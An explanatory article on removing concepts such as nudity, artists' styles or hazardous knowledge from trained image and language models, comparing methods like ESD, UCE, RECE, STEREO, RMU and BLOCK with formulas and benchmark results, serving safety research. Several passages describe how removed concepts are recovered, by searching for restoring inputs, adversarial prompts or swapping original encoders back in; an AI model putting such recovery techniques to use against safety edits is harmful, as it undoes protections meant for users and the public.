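# Removing concepts from trained generative models: how well it serves safety and bias goals

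## What concept removal is and what it is asked to do

Concept removal means changing a trained generative model so that it stops producing one chosen thing, such as nudity, a living painter's style, or working instructions in a hazardous field. A concept is anything an observer can judge present or absent in an output. It can be as concrete as a cat, and *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of the methods, extends the term to abstractions such as "freedom". Researchers also call the practice concept erasure or unlearning. Most of their work dates from 2023 or later and concerns text-to-image models, which turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture.

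A typical case of concept removal begins when a developer tests a newly trained image model and finds nudity that nobody requested. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues documented this in Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change. They gave it short prompts that named a nationality and the human body, generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, and ran a nudity detector on the results. On average, 35% of the images were explicit, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. The training data explain much of this gap. Of the 100 training images closest to the Japanese version of the phrase, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. Hosted commercial models had a milder form of the problem. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an early version that occasionally returned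 suggestive images when asked for a person having a picnic in a park.

The obvious remedy is to remove explicit images from the training data and retrain the model, as the makers of Stable Diffusion did for version 2.0. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) reports that this took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor). In the paper's test on a fixed set of prompts, version 2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from the old version. Developers who can't spend that much computing time on a partial fix will look for a way to change the model they already have. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) also cites the cost of retraining as the reason the field usually edits pretrained models.

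These numbers are only a rough guide to how often an ordinary user would run into the problem. The fixed set of prompts is I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues gathered from real users. Only 1.5% of the prompts are toxic in their wording, yet 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them counted as inappropriate. But the researchers found the prompts by searching a public gallery for keywords connected with subjects such as violence and sex, so the set heavily over-represents prompts likely to produce inappropriate images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained their own image models and found about 1% unsafe outputs on harmless prompts; nearly all the danger came from prompts written to elicit unsafe images. They also tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026 on a mixture dominated by such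 adversarial prompts, and found that the share of unsafe images rose with release date by about six percentage points a year.

### How a text-to-image model turns words into a picture

Most of these systems are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to an image in many small steps until only noise remains, and teach a neural network to estimate the noise at each step. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, and subtracts a little of that estimate. It repeats this, typically around 50 times, until a picture is left.

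Stable Diffusion, the model in most removal experiments, has three parts, which Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, lay out. An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller numerical form, the latent, and expands the finished latent back into a picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. Between them sits the denoising network, whose training objective is

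$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert n - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the encoded prompt, $n$ is the noise the developers added, and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)$ is the network's estimate of $n$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ until this estimate is close to $n$.

Words meet the image in layers called cross-attention. For each location in the unfinished picture, the network computes a query $Q$; for each word (strictly, each token) of the prompt, it computes a key $K$ and a value $V$. The layer's output is

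$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The better a location's query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value flows into that location. With the prompt "a red car beside a lake", the patch that is turning into bodywork would draw mostly on "red" and "car".

Some of a picture's content comes from outside cross-attention. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars made from different prompts. Cross-attention's contribution depended on whether the prompt included the word "car", but self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, added car-like features either way. If the developer trying to remove nudity uses an edit that only cuts the link between a word and its image, the edit will miss nudity that appears without the word.

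One more piece of machinery, classifier-free guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt closely. During training the developers leave out the prompt at random, so that the same network can predict noise with text and without it. At each step of generation the network makes both predictions, and the program combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right]$$

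The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes to the prediction, and the guidance scale $\alpha$, which is greater than 1, amplifies it. For example, if the prediction for one number in the latent is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. Subtracting the difference that "nudity" would make moves generation away from nudity. Schramowski and colleagues do this while the image is being generated, and several removal methods use the same subtraction as a training signal for a lasting edit to the model.

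Autoregressive image generators, another family, build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Few removal methods existed for them when *EAR* (2025) proposed one, so results from diffusion models may not apply to every current product.

### Where a developer can step in

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, sort safeguards by the stage at which they act: filtering the training data, adjusting the trained parameters, steering generation, and screening the output. Counting choices about training as a separate stage, and grouping prompt checks with output checks, gives a developer five points at which to intervene.

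Before training, data filtering removes examples of the concept. Nobody filters exhaustively at web scale, and *VisualErase* (2026) gives the difficulty of doing so as the reason trained models still reproduce explicit content and artists' styles. During training, the developer can choose a text encoder that its makers have adjusted for safety, or add a round of training on human preferences.

Post-hoc concept removal intervenes at the third point, by changing the weights of the finished model. The developer either fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further on a small set of examples) or directly calculates new values for some parameters. The edited model then replaces the original.

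At the fourth point, the program leaves the weights unchanged and steers each picture during generation, as in the subtraction above. The strength of the steering is hard to set. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes this to safety signals that combine many kinds of harm, so that weak steering leaves unsafe content in place and strong steering damages harmless features. Kim and Qi count such steering as concept erasure too. It is more practical to use "removal" only for changes to the model itself, because steering and changes to the model differ in who can undo them.

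The fifth point is filtering prompts and finished images, which hosted services rely on. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filtered training data, a policy check that refuses some requests before they reach the image model, and a monitor that can block inputs and finished images. None of these safeguards edits the trained weights to remove a concept. On prompts OpenAI designed to produce forbidden images, the main model's system let an unsafe image through 1.09% of the time.

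A company that runs a model on its own servers can rely on filters because users cannot switch them off. That protection is lost once the weights are public. The first Stable Diffusion shipped with a safety filter that anyone with the code could disable, which is why Gandikota and colleagues wanted to change the parameters themselves. The case for removing concepts after training is strongest for open-weight models, although their users are also the best equipped to reverse the removal.

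For language models, researchers usually call concept removal "unlearning." It means changing a trained model's parameters so that the model no longer provides a body of knowledge, such as how to make a toxic molecule, but answers other questions as before.

### Suppression and deletion

An edited model may have suppressed a concept rather than deleted it. A suppressed concept no longer appears under ordinary prompts, but the model may still be able to produce it, for instance when a prompt describes its features one by one without naming it. Deletion would mean that the model could not produce the concept under any prompt.

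*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between two mechanisms. In "guidance-based avoidance", the edit redirects generation and may leave intact whatever the model learned about the concept. In "destruction-based removal", the edit lowers the probability that the model produces the concept at all. The two can look identical in the model's outputs. If someone asks the edited model for a dog and gets a coherent picture without one, the picture shows little more than that the prompt no longer produces a dog. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model also returns a coherent picture for a random string of letters.

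The field's statement of its goal makes the confusion easy. Kim and Qi write it as $SD(y_{\text{erase}}) \notin \{x_{\text{erase}}\}$, meaning that when the prompt $y_{\text{erase}}$ includes the concept, the output must not be one of the images $x_{\text{erase}}$ that typically show it. A model that only suppresses the concept can satisfy this condition, and so can one that still fails the developer in the opening case, whose prompts never mentioned nudity.

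In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that nobody could circumvent their method's edits, even with access to the model's weights. Lu and colleagues later recovered concepts from models edited with that method, using inputs other than ordinary prompts. A successful recovery test shows that a concept was not deleted, but failed tests cannot prove deletion because an untried input might still recover it. It seems safer to describe the concept as suppressed by default, and to accompany any stronger claim with a list of the tests that failed to recover it.

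Even a perfect edit would guarantee little about a model's outputs. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, observe that nobody can find a concept in a model's parameters and delete it like a row in a database. Developers can train a new model without certain data, which is what these researchers mean by "removal". But a model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still produce something that resembles him, because generative models combine what they have learned.

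### What would count as success

People use concept removal for at least four goals, each of which needs its own evidence: reducing harmful outputs, giving finer control over what a model makes, complying with rules, and reducing demographic bias.

For harm, the natural measure is a rate. Friedrich and colleagues define it as

$$q_G(\theta;\pi) = \Pr_{t \sim \pi,\; y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid t)}\left[G(y) = 1\right]$$

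The unsafe rate is how often a judge $G$ calls an image $y$ unsafe when the model generates it from a prompt $t$ drawn from a collection $\pi$. An edit succeeds if it greatly lowers this rate on the same prompts with the same judge. The choice of prompts and judge matters a great deal. A children's drawing app needs a rate near zero on everyday prompts. The publisher of open weights also needs a low rate on hostile prompts, and needs attempts to recover the removed concept to fail. The judge's false positives limit how low a rate can be measured. With their strongest steering, Schramowski and colleagues cut inappropriate images on I2P from 39% to 9%, but their classifier flagged harmless images at roughly the same 9% rate, so the measurement could not distinguish a true rate of 9% from one near zero.

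Taken alone, the harm rate would give a perfect score to a model that painted only grey squares. Control therefore has a second side, which *SELECT* (2025) puts into one expression. An edit $\Delta$ to the weights $W$ should minimise

$$D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(c_t),\, f_W(a)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(C_r),\, f_W(C_r)\big)$$

where $f$ stands for the model's behaviour and $D$ for a measure of difference. The first term is small when the edited model, given the target concept $c_t$, behaves as the original did for a replacement concept $a$ (the papers call it the anchor): "Van Gogh" now yields a generic painting. The second is small when the retained concepts $C_r$, everything the developer wants to keep, come out as before. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the developer cares about the second relative to the first. The observable result is a pair of scores, and one without the other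 says little. Control also includes degree, since a professional artist and a four-year-old, to take the example of Schramowski and colleagues, need different limits.

The evidence needed to show compliance with a rule depends on what the rule governs. If it forbids certain outputs, the evidence is a count of forbidden outputs, much as it is for harm. If it gives a person the right to have data deleted, clean outputs may be irrelevant, because, as Bogen and colleagues note, such a request might have nothing to do with what the model generates. Success would then mean showing that the person's data no longer influence the parameters, which cannot be done by inspecting generated images.

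Of the goals set for concept removal, reducing bias suits it least. Xie and colleagues list skewed depictions of gender, race and age among the risks that motivate concept erasure, but a skew is a property of a set of outputs, not of any single one. One picture of a male chief executive is unobjectionable, while ninety-five men in a hundred pictures is a problem if the prompt did not mention gender. Deleting "man" would reduce the ninety-five to none, which is another skew. Debiasing means bringing unspecified attributes to a chosen distribution, so the evidence for it has to come from counts over many images of the same unspecific prompt.

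Suppression can still help when the skew is in how often a harmful concept appears. When Schramowski and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion away from inappropriate content, explicit images fell to 12.0% for Japan and about 9% on average, which brought Japan from more than twice the average to about 1.3 times. The pattern was weaker but remained, as countries with more nudity before the change still tended to have more after it (a rank correlation of 0.52), and the researchers concluded that steering alone was not enough. DALL·E 3's skew involved no harmful concept to suppress. The people it generated were disproportionately white, young and female, and OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to specify more varied people. Measuring the success of such a fix requires someone to choose a target distribution first, and OpenAI concedes that its own choice may not match any particular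 culture or region.

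## Choosing a removal method and applying it

The developer who found nudity that nobody had requested now has to choose a method for removing it. The choice depends largely on whether outsiders will get the weights and whether the concept appears only when a prompt names it. The model's age also matters, because researchers developed most removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and several do not run on its successors. The methods from 2023 and 2024 are still the place to start, because those from 2026 mostly recombine their components.

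### Fine-tuning against the concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the 2023 method of Gandikota and colleagues, needs only the concept's name. The model itself supplies the training signal, so the developer does not have to collect pictures. The aim is to make an image less probable the more strongly the original model connects it with the concept:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

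Here $\theta^*$ is the original model, which stays frozen, $\theta$ is the copy being edited, and $c$ is the target concept. $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the probability, according to the original, that image $x$ shows the concept, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. A diffusion model gives no direct access to these probabilities. Its noise predictions do correspond to their gradients, meaning the direction in which a small change would make an image more probable. Applying Bayes' rule and taking gradients therefore turns the aim into a target for the noise prediction:

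$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\right]$$

This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. In each training step, the program has the copy start generating a picture from the prompt "nudity" and stops it partway, while the picture is still noisy. The frozen original predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The program combines the two predictions using the formula and adjusts the copy to bring its own prediction closer to the result. ESD repeats this step 1,000 times.

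In the earlier guidance example, the model predicted 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. With $\eta = 1$, the training target is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If training succeeds and the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2, prompting with the word at a guidance scale of 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.5, so the prompt now pushes the picture away from the concept it names. The original model gave 0.9.

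The developer also has to decide which parameters to train. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, and ESD-u changes all the others. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to remove Van Gogh's style, the style disappeared from pictures whose prompts named him, and other painters' styles hardly changed. ESD-u also removed parts of his style from pictures in other painters' styles. This broader effect is a drawback when the target is one painter, but the developer trying to remove nudity needs it. On the I2P prompts, ESD-u produced 134 images with exposed body parts, about a third as many as the retrained Stable Diffusion 2.0. To test style removal, 13 people rated on a five-point scale whether a picture came from the same artist as five real works. Pictures from ESD-x averaged 1.12, and pictures from a model steered during generation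 averaged 2.00. Genuine works by the artist averaged only 3.85, so the raters were not certain even about real matches.

Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed only from 83% to 92%, while the damage to pictures of ordinary objects grew about fivefold. Removal is also incomplete for some concepts. After ESD-u was used to remove "church", a classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the pictures, because the edit had mostly removed the crosses.

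Choosing between two fixed groups of layers now looks coarse. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CeFlune, a method that runs the model once with a prompt for the concept and once with empty text, and records how each linear module responds during generation. It then trains only the modules whose responses differ between the two runs, pulling those responses toward the original model's responses to empty text.

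### Solving for the new weights

A second family skips training altogether. In cross-attention, the key and the value of a phrase are each the product of a matrix and the phrase's embedding, the vector that the text encoder assigns to it. A developer who knows what each phrase should produce can therefore calculate the matrix that produces it. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, state the problem as least squares:

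$$\min_{W} \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

$E$ is the list of phrases to edit, and $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}} c_i^*$ is the output that the old matrix gave for the replacement concept $c_i^*$. $P$ is the list of phrases to preserve. The first sum is small when every target phrase yields its replacement's output, and the second is small when the preserved phrases come out as before. Because the expression is quadratic in $W$, its minimum has an exact formula:

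$$W = A B^{-1}, \qquad A = \sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^{\top} + W^{\text{old}} \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{\top}, \qquad B = \sum_{E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{\top}$$

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) applies this formula to the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, which takes less than a minute. To remove an artist, the developer maps the artist's name to "art", and to remove nudity, the developer maps the word to the empty prompt. With other targets, the same formula can shift gender ratios. Later versions add a penalty on any change to the matrix. *Empty SPACE* (2026) points out that this penalty also guarantees that $B$ has an inverse, which a short list of phrases would not.

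A two-dimensional example shows both what the formula does and what it leaves undone. Let the old matrix be the identity, so that every phrase comes out as it went in. The target phrase is (1, 0), its replacement is (0, 1), and the developer wants to keep the phrase (0.6, 0.8). Filling in $A$ and $B$ gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 1.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

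The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, so the edit meets both requirements exactly. But a related phrase that the developer forgot to list, (0.8, 0.6), used to come out unchanged and now comes out as (0.45, 0.95). This unintended change occurs because the same matrix applies to every phrase.

The old output is also still available. The input (−0.33, 1.33) yields (1, 0), the output the target phrase used to produce, so the edit redirected the phrase but deleted nothing. A better choice of numbers could not have helped. Any matrix that meets both requirements produces (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and because these point in different directions, combinations of them reach every point in the plane.

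In a real model, the vectors have hundreds of entries and a single input would have to reproduce the old outputs in many layers at once, so an exact match may not exist, but a close one may be enough. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculated the input whose outputs in the edited layers were closest to the old ones. When given that input, a UCE-edited model produced nudity again.

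They turned the finding into a method called RECE. It makes a UCE edit, finds the input that best restores the concept, removes that input too, and repeats. Removing the restoring input at full length ruined unrelated pictures, so RECE penalises its length. A shorter vector changes the matrix less when the next edit removes it. In the toy layer, a penalty of 0.1 shortens the input to (−0.26, 1.12), which still yields (0.84, 0.03), most of the old output. Three rounds take about three seconds. On I2P, a detector counted 646 exposed body parts in images from the original model, 186 after UCE, 121 after ESD-u and 66 after RECE.

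That last comparison complicates the advice about layers. RECE changes only cross-attention, yet it did better than ESD-u on prompts that seldom mention nudity, which are the cases ESD-u is meant for. A likely reason is that editing a direction in the matrix alters every phrase that overlaps with it, even if the phrase lacks the forbidden word. The toy example's side effect had the same cause. This is only one test with one detector, but it is a reason to try the three-second edit before the longer one.

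Closed-form edits can also remove many concepts at once, but the number is limited. UCE removed 100 artists with little loss of image quality but failed badly at 500. Its successors listed by Kim and Qi include MACE, which adds small trained adapters and handles up to 100 concepts, and EMCID, which makes more than 1,000 changes.

The 2026 versions change how developers build the lists and how the update uses them. *Empty SPACE* repeats the closed-form update until most entries in the resulting matrix are zero. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) uses the model itself to build the lists. Its method, PARSE, measures how each word in the text encoder's vocabulary changes the noise prediction and keeps the words whose effect is most similar to the target's. It then drops any word whose images do not consistently show the target, so that removing "apple" does not also remove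 "fruit".

PARSE also replaces redirection with projection, which strips a direction out of every value the layer produces. Before doing so, it subtracts whatever the target shares with the retained phrases. In the toy layer, (1, 0) minus its overlap with (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.64, −0.48), and projecting that direction away gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

The projection leaves the retained phrase unchanged and shrinks the target to (0.36, 0.48). Every output of this layer now lies on one line, so no input can make it produce the old output, (1, 0). A two-dimensional layer loses a lot this way, because it can now express only one direction, but a real layer has hundreds of directions and loses much less. The rest of the network keeps what it learned, so Saha and colleagues continue to search for inputs that bring the concept back. They add a new direction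 to the projection only if it does not conflict with the retained phrases.

### Choosing the replacement concept

UCE requires the user to choose a concept to replace the target. Early methods used a generic replacement, such as "a photo" or the empty prompt. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was a good choice in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They used 25 object classes in five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment). They removed one class from each group seven times, each time with a different replacement: a synonym, two closely related concepts, the general category, two unrelated concepts, and the empty prompt. After each edit, they generated 500 images of every class and counted how often a classifier's top five predictions included the correct class.

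Synonyms disturbed the other classes least but, as expected, failed to remove the target, since a phrase like "waste collection vehicle" still describes a garbage truck. Unrelated replacements did about as much harm as the empty prompt. Close relatives worked best in all five groups, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" and "moving van" for "garbage truck". All the types of replacement mostly harmed the target's neighbours. The exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which the original model already drew badly and which almost every edit made worse.

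In the toy layer, the matrix changes less if the developer maps the target (1, 0) to its neighbour's output, (0.8, 0.6), rather than to (0, 1). The neighbour's output then shifts by 0.22, to (0.73, 0.81), instead of by 0.49. But the target's new output still points largely in its old direction, and a replacement closer to a synonym removes less of the concept.

Picking relatives by hand is slow for a long list, so Bui and colleagues automated it in a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE). It solves

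$$\min_{\theta'} \max_{c_t} \left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(c_t) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_t) - \epsilon_\theta(c_t) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $c_e$ is the target, $c_t$ a candidate replacement, $\theta$ the original model and $\theta'$ the edited one. The inner search looks for a replacement that makes both terms large. A large first term rules out synonyms, since a synonym's prediction would already be close to the target's. A large second term means that the edit is disturbing the candidate, which marks it as a neighbour. The outer step then trains the model to shrink both. The replacement can be a blend of several concepts, which helps when no single word fits.

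*AEGIS* (2026), by contrast, attributes the weakness of many edits to replacements that lie too near the centre of the words related to the target, which leaves information about the concept that a hostile prompt can reach. The two results are compatible because Bui and colleagues based their advice on prompts that named the classes directly, where a near neighbour is enough. A developer who expects people to try to recover the concept should choose a more distant replacement and accept more damage.

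Choosing a replacement is harder for nudity, because the concept has no obvious neighbour or broader category. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite each prompt, rather than choosing a single replacement for the concept. The rewritten prompt dresses the person and keeps everything else the same, and training uses the pairs of original and rewritten prompts. The choice also takes judgement when a concept has many possible replacements. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) notes that "Barack Obama" could become "person", "African American" or "U.S. president", and leaves the decision to the user.

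The paper's contribution is to limit how far the target concept moves once the user has chosen a replacement. One term in the training loss pushes the target's key and value vectors away from their original positions until the similarity falls below a threshold. Another term keeps the target from drifting too far from the replacement by requiring it to retain a set share of their original similarity. Suppose "nurse" starts at 0.9 similarity to "professional" and "street performer" at 0.4. If each must retain 80%, the minimums are 0.72 for "nurse" and 0.32 for "street performer". A single fixed threshold would be too loose for "nurse" or too strict for "street performer".

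### Training against attempts to bring the concept back

RECE alternates between finding ways to recover the erased concept and blocking them. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) separates these steps. The first stage uses adversarial training only to search for inputs that recover the concept. The second stage fine-tunes the model once against those inputs, with a replacement concept in the training objective to limit the damage. Searching thoroughly and then editing once avoids the accumulated damage of many small edits.

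STEREO resisted attacks that got past earlier methods, and it is still the standard for robustness in 2026. According to *SuMa* (2025), that resistance reduced image quality. SuMa also covers many inputs at once, but it treats the target as a whole region of the embedding space and maps it onto a nearby region, so that "garbage truck" becomes a semi-trailer truck. *AEGIS* updates its adversarial target throughout training and adjusts the gradients to protect unrelated concepts. Chatthee and colleagues attribute most of the damage to STEREO's second stage, the edit. Since the search and the edit are separate modules, they suggest keeping the search and replacing the edit with their bounded loss.

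Farashah and colleagues use a different kind of adversary, a small network called a discriminator. They train it to distinguish the encoding of a prompt containing the concept from the encoding of the same prompt rewritten without it, while training the text encoder to make the two indistinguishable. If the image network receives the same vectors for both prompts, it has no basis for drawing them differently. The training uses no attack prompts and takes only seconds, yet the edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 held up well against the attacks they tried.

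### Steering each picture as it forms

Safe Latent Diffusion, the steering method of Schramowski and colleagues, needs an extra noise prediction at every step for its subtraction. Other methods act on the prompt. SAFREE identifies the part of the embedding space that unsafe words occupy and removes the component of each prompt word that lies in it. SEOT runs a small optimisation on the embeddings of every prompt, which slows generation.

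SAeUron and Receler take a middle course by adding a trained module to the frozen network. SAeUron's module separates the network's internal signals into features and blocks those that belong to the target concept. Receler's module sits after the cross-attention layers. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that removing either module restores the original behaviour.

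Fine-tuning requires extra computation only once, while steering adds a little to every image for as long as the service runs, so which method uses less overall depends on traffic. Steering is more flexible, because a company that runs its own servers can add a concept the day someone complains or change the strength for each customer. Like an output filter, however, steering offers no protection once the weights are public.

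### Redirecting knowledge in a language model

A language model has no noise predictions to reverse and no pictures to steer. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, works on the internal vectors that the model computes as it reads. The developer supplies two collections of text: forget data, such as papers on dangerous pathogens, and retain data, such as general prose. Fine-tuning then minimises

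$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\lVert h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\lVert h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\theta^*}(x_r) \rVert^2$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the vector at a chosen layer for a token of text $x$, and $\theta^*$ is the original model. The vector $u$ has length one and a random direction that the developer fixes before training, $c$ sets how far the representations move, and $\alpha$ weighs the two goals. The first term drags everything the model computes about forget text toward the same meaningless point, so the later layers have little to work with. The second holds the representations of other text in place. Only a few layers change.

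The paper's benchmark, WMDP, consists of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU lowers scores on the biology questions with little loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The same paper lists as drawbacks that RMU has to compute gradients over both collections and that nobody can tell from the resulting weights what the edit did.

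Later variants adjust the target vector. Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed $c$ with a multiple of the original vector's length, so that the push scales with the vector. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that a random push ignores which features carry the hazardous knowledge and which are shared with harmless text, and it limits the change accordingly. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random vector with one that represents truthfulness. The models still unlearned the hazardous material and also scored higher on a test of truthful answers, so the choice of target has consequences in language models too, even when it is made at random.

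Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) later adapted RMU to image models in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*. They first pushed the output of the text encoder's first block toward random vectors. This cut the rate of nudity on a subset of I2P from 24.8% to 0.75%, but ordinary pictures no longer matched their prompts, since early layers hold features that many concepts share. Their final method, HiRM, still changes only the first block's weights but applies the loss at the last block, where the encoder represents the meaning of the whole phrase. The target can be random or a broader category, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh".

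### Newer image models

Many of these methods break on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, both from 2024, because these models differ from the ones above. They use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy latent should move toward a finished image. They also process words and image patches together in one transformer, which updates the representation of the text at every layer. *EraseAnything++* (2026) points out that FLUX therefore has no separate cross-attention layer to edit. It also identifies the T5 text encoder as an obstacle, because older methods expect a different encoder, CLIP.

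Research on concept removal has been slow to cover newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. Li, Liu and colleagues checked the original papers and official code for 22 earlier methods and found that five covered FLUX and one covered Stable Diffusion 3. *GEM* (2026) left STEREO and Receler out of its comparisons because neither the methods nor their available code worked on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. So a published robustness result for Stable Diffusion 1.4 may be of no use to someone with a current model.

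One option is to retrain the layers that replaced cross-attention. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes EraseAnything as training small add-on matrices in FLUX at two levels, where the lower level removes the target and the upper level protects unrelated concepts. Steering is easier to adapt to models like FLUX. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) takes the difference between the velocities for the target and for a replacement, and corrects the image only when its own velocity points toward the target. In tests on FLUX that removed three objects at a time, its accuracy on the removed objects averaged about 3% over ten combinations, compared with 23% for ESD and 21% for EraseAnything. Its accuracy on the other objects averaged 72%, compared with 69% for ESD and 55% for EraseAnything. A fine-tuning method that maps the target to a broader concept removed slightly more than any of these, but its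 accuracy on the other objects was only 61%.

Another way is to modify the text encoder, which processes the prompt before it reaches the transformer. An encoder edited with HiRM works in FLUX without further training, but HiRM edits only the CLIP encoder, and FLUX also uses T5. Farashah and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5, including T5, and their method had the lowest attack success rate in their comparison. Anyone who downloads a model with a modified encoder can replace it with the original.

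Kumar and colleagues designed BLOCK with that weakness in mind. It replaces the narrow layer through which text must pass from the text encoder to the image network with a transcoder. This small network learns to copy the layer's behaviour while passing each token through a long list of features, only 32 of which can be active at once. To remove "Van Gogh", the program finds the features that are active for his name and rewrites the transcoder's output weights so that they produce what the empty prompt would. This is the same redirection that UCE uses, but applied where the concepts overlap less. BLOCK also works on Infinity, an autoregressive image generator.

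UCE, the older algebraic method, worked better than the discussion of missing layers suggests. On FLUX, Kumar and colleagues counted 605 nudity detections from I2P prompts before any edit, 199 after EraseAnything, 173 after UCE and 153 after BLOCK. When they removed objects from Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE succeeded 84% of the time and BLOCK 68%, although BLOCK did less damage to everything else. They describe BLOCK as impossible to remove even for someone with full access to the weights. That claim is too strong for a model whose original weights are already public, because anyone can download the original layer and put it back.

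### Comparing the methods

For the opening case, the closed-form edit is a sensible first step because it takes seconds. Fine-tuning or an adversarial search is worth the extra time only if tests show that the concept comes back too easily. A hosted service can begin with steering. In the last column of the table, "yes" means that the removal is stored in the weights and needs no extra code, though the model may still retain the concept.

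| Method | Cost | Access and material needed | Can the weights be released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1,000 training steps per concept | Weights; the concept's name | Yes |
| UCE | Under a minute | Weights; replacement and list of phrases to keep | Yes |
| RECE | About 3 seconds | As for UCE | Yes |
| STEREO | An adversarial search, then one round of fine-tuning | Weights; replacement concept | Yes, but no working version for FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3 in GEM's comparison |
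| TEA, HiRM | Short fine-tuning of the text encoder (seconds for TEA) | Text encoder; prompts with the concept, plus rewritten partners for TEA | Yes, until a user swaps in the original encoder |
| BLOCK | 10 to 100 minutes per model, then about a second per concept; 0.2 to 0.6 seconds extra per image | Weights; a set of text prompts | Yes, if the original layer is not already public |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, SAFREE, Differential Vector Erasure | No training; extra work for every image | Control of the generation code | No, the weights are the unedited ones |
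| RMU | Fine-tuning of a few layers | Weights; forget and retain texts | Yes |

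## Testing whether the concept is gone

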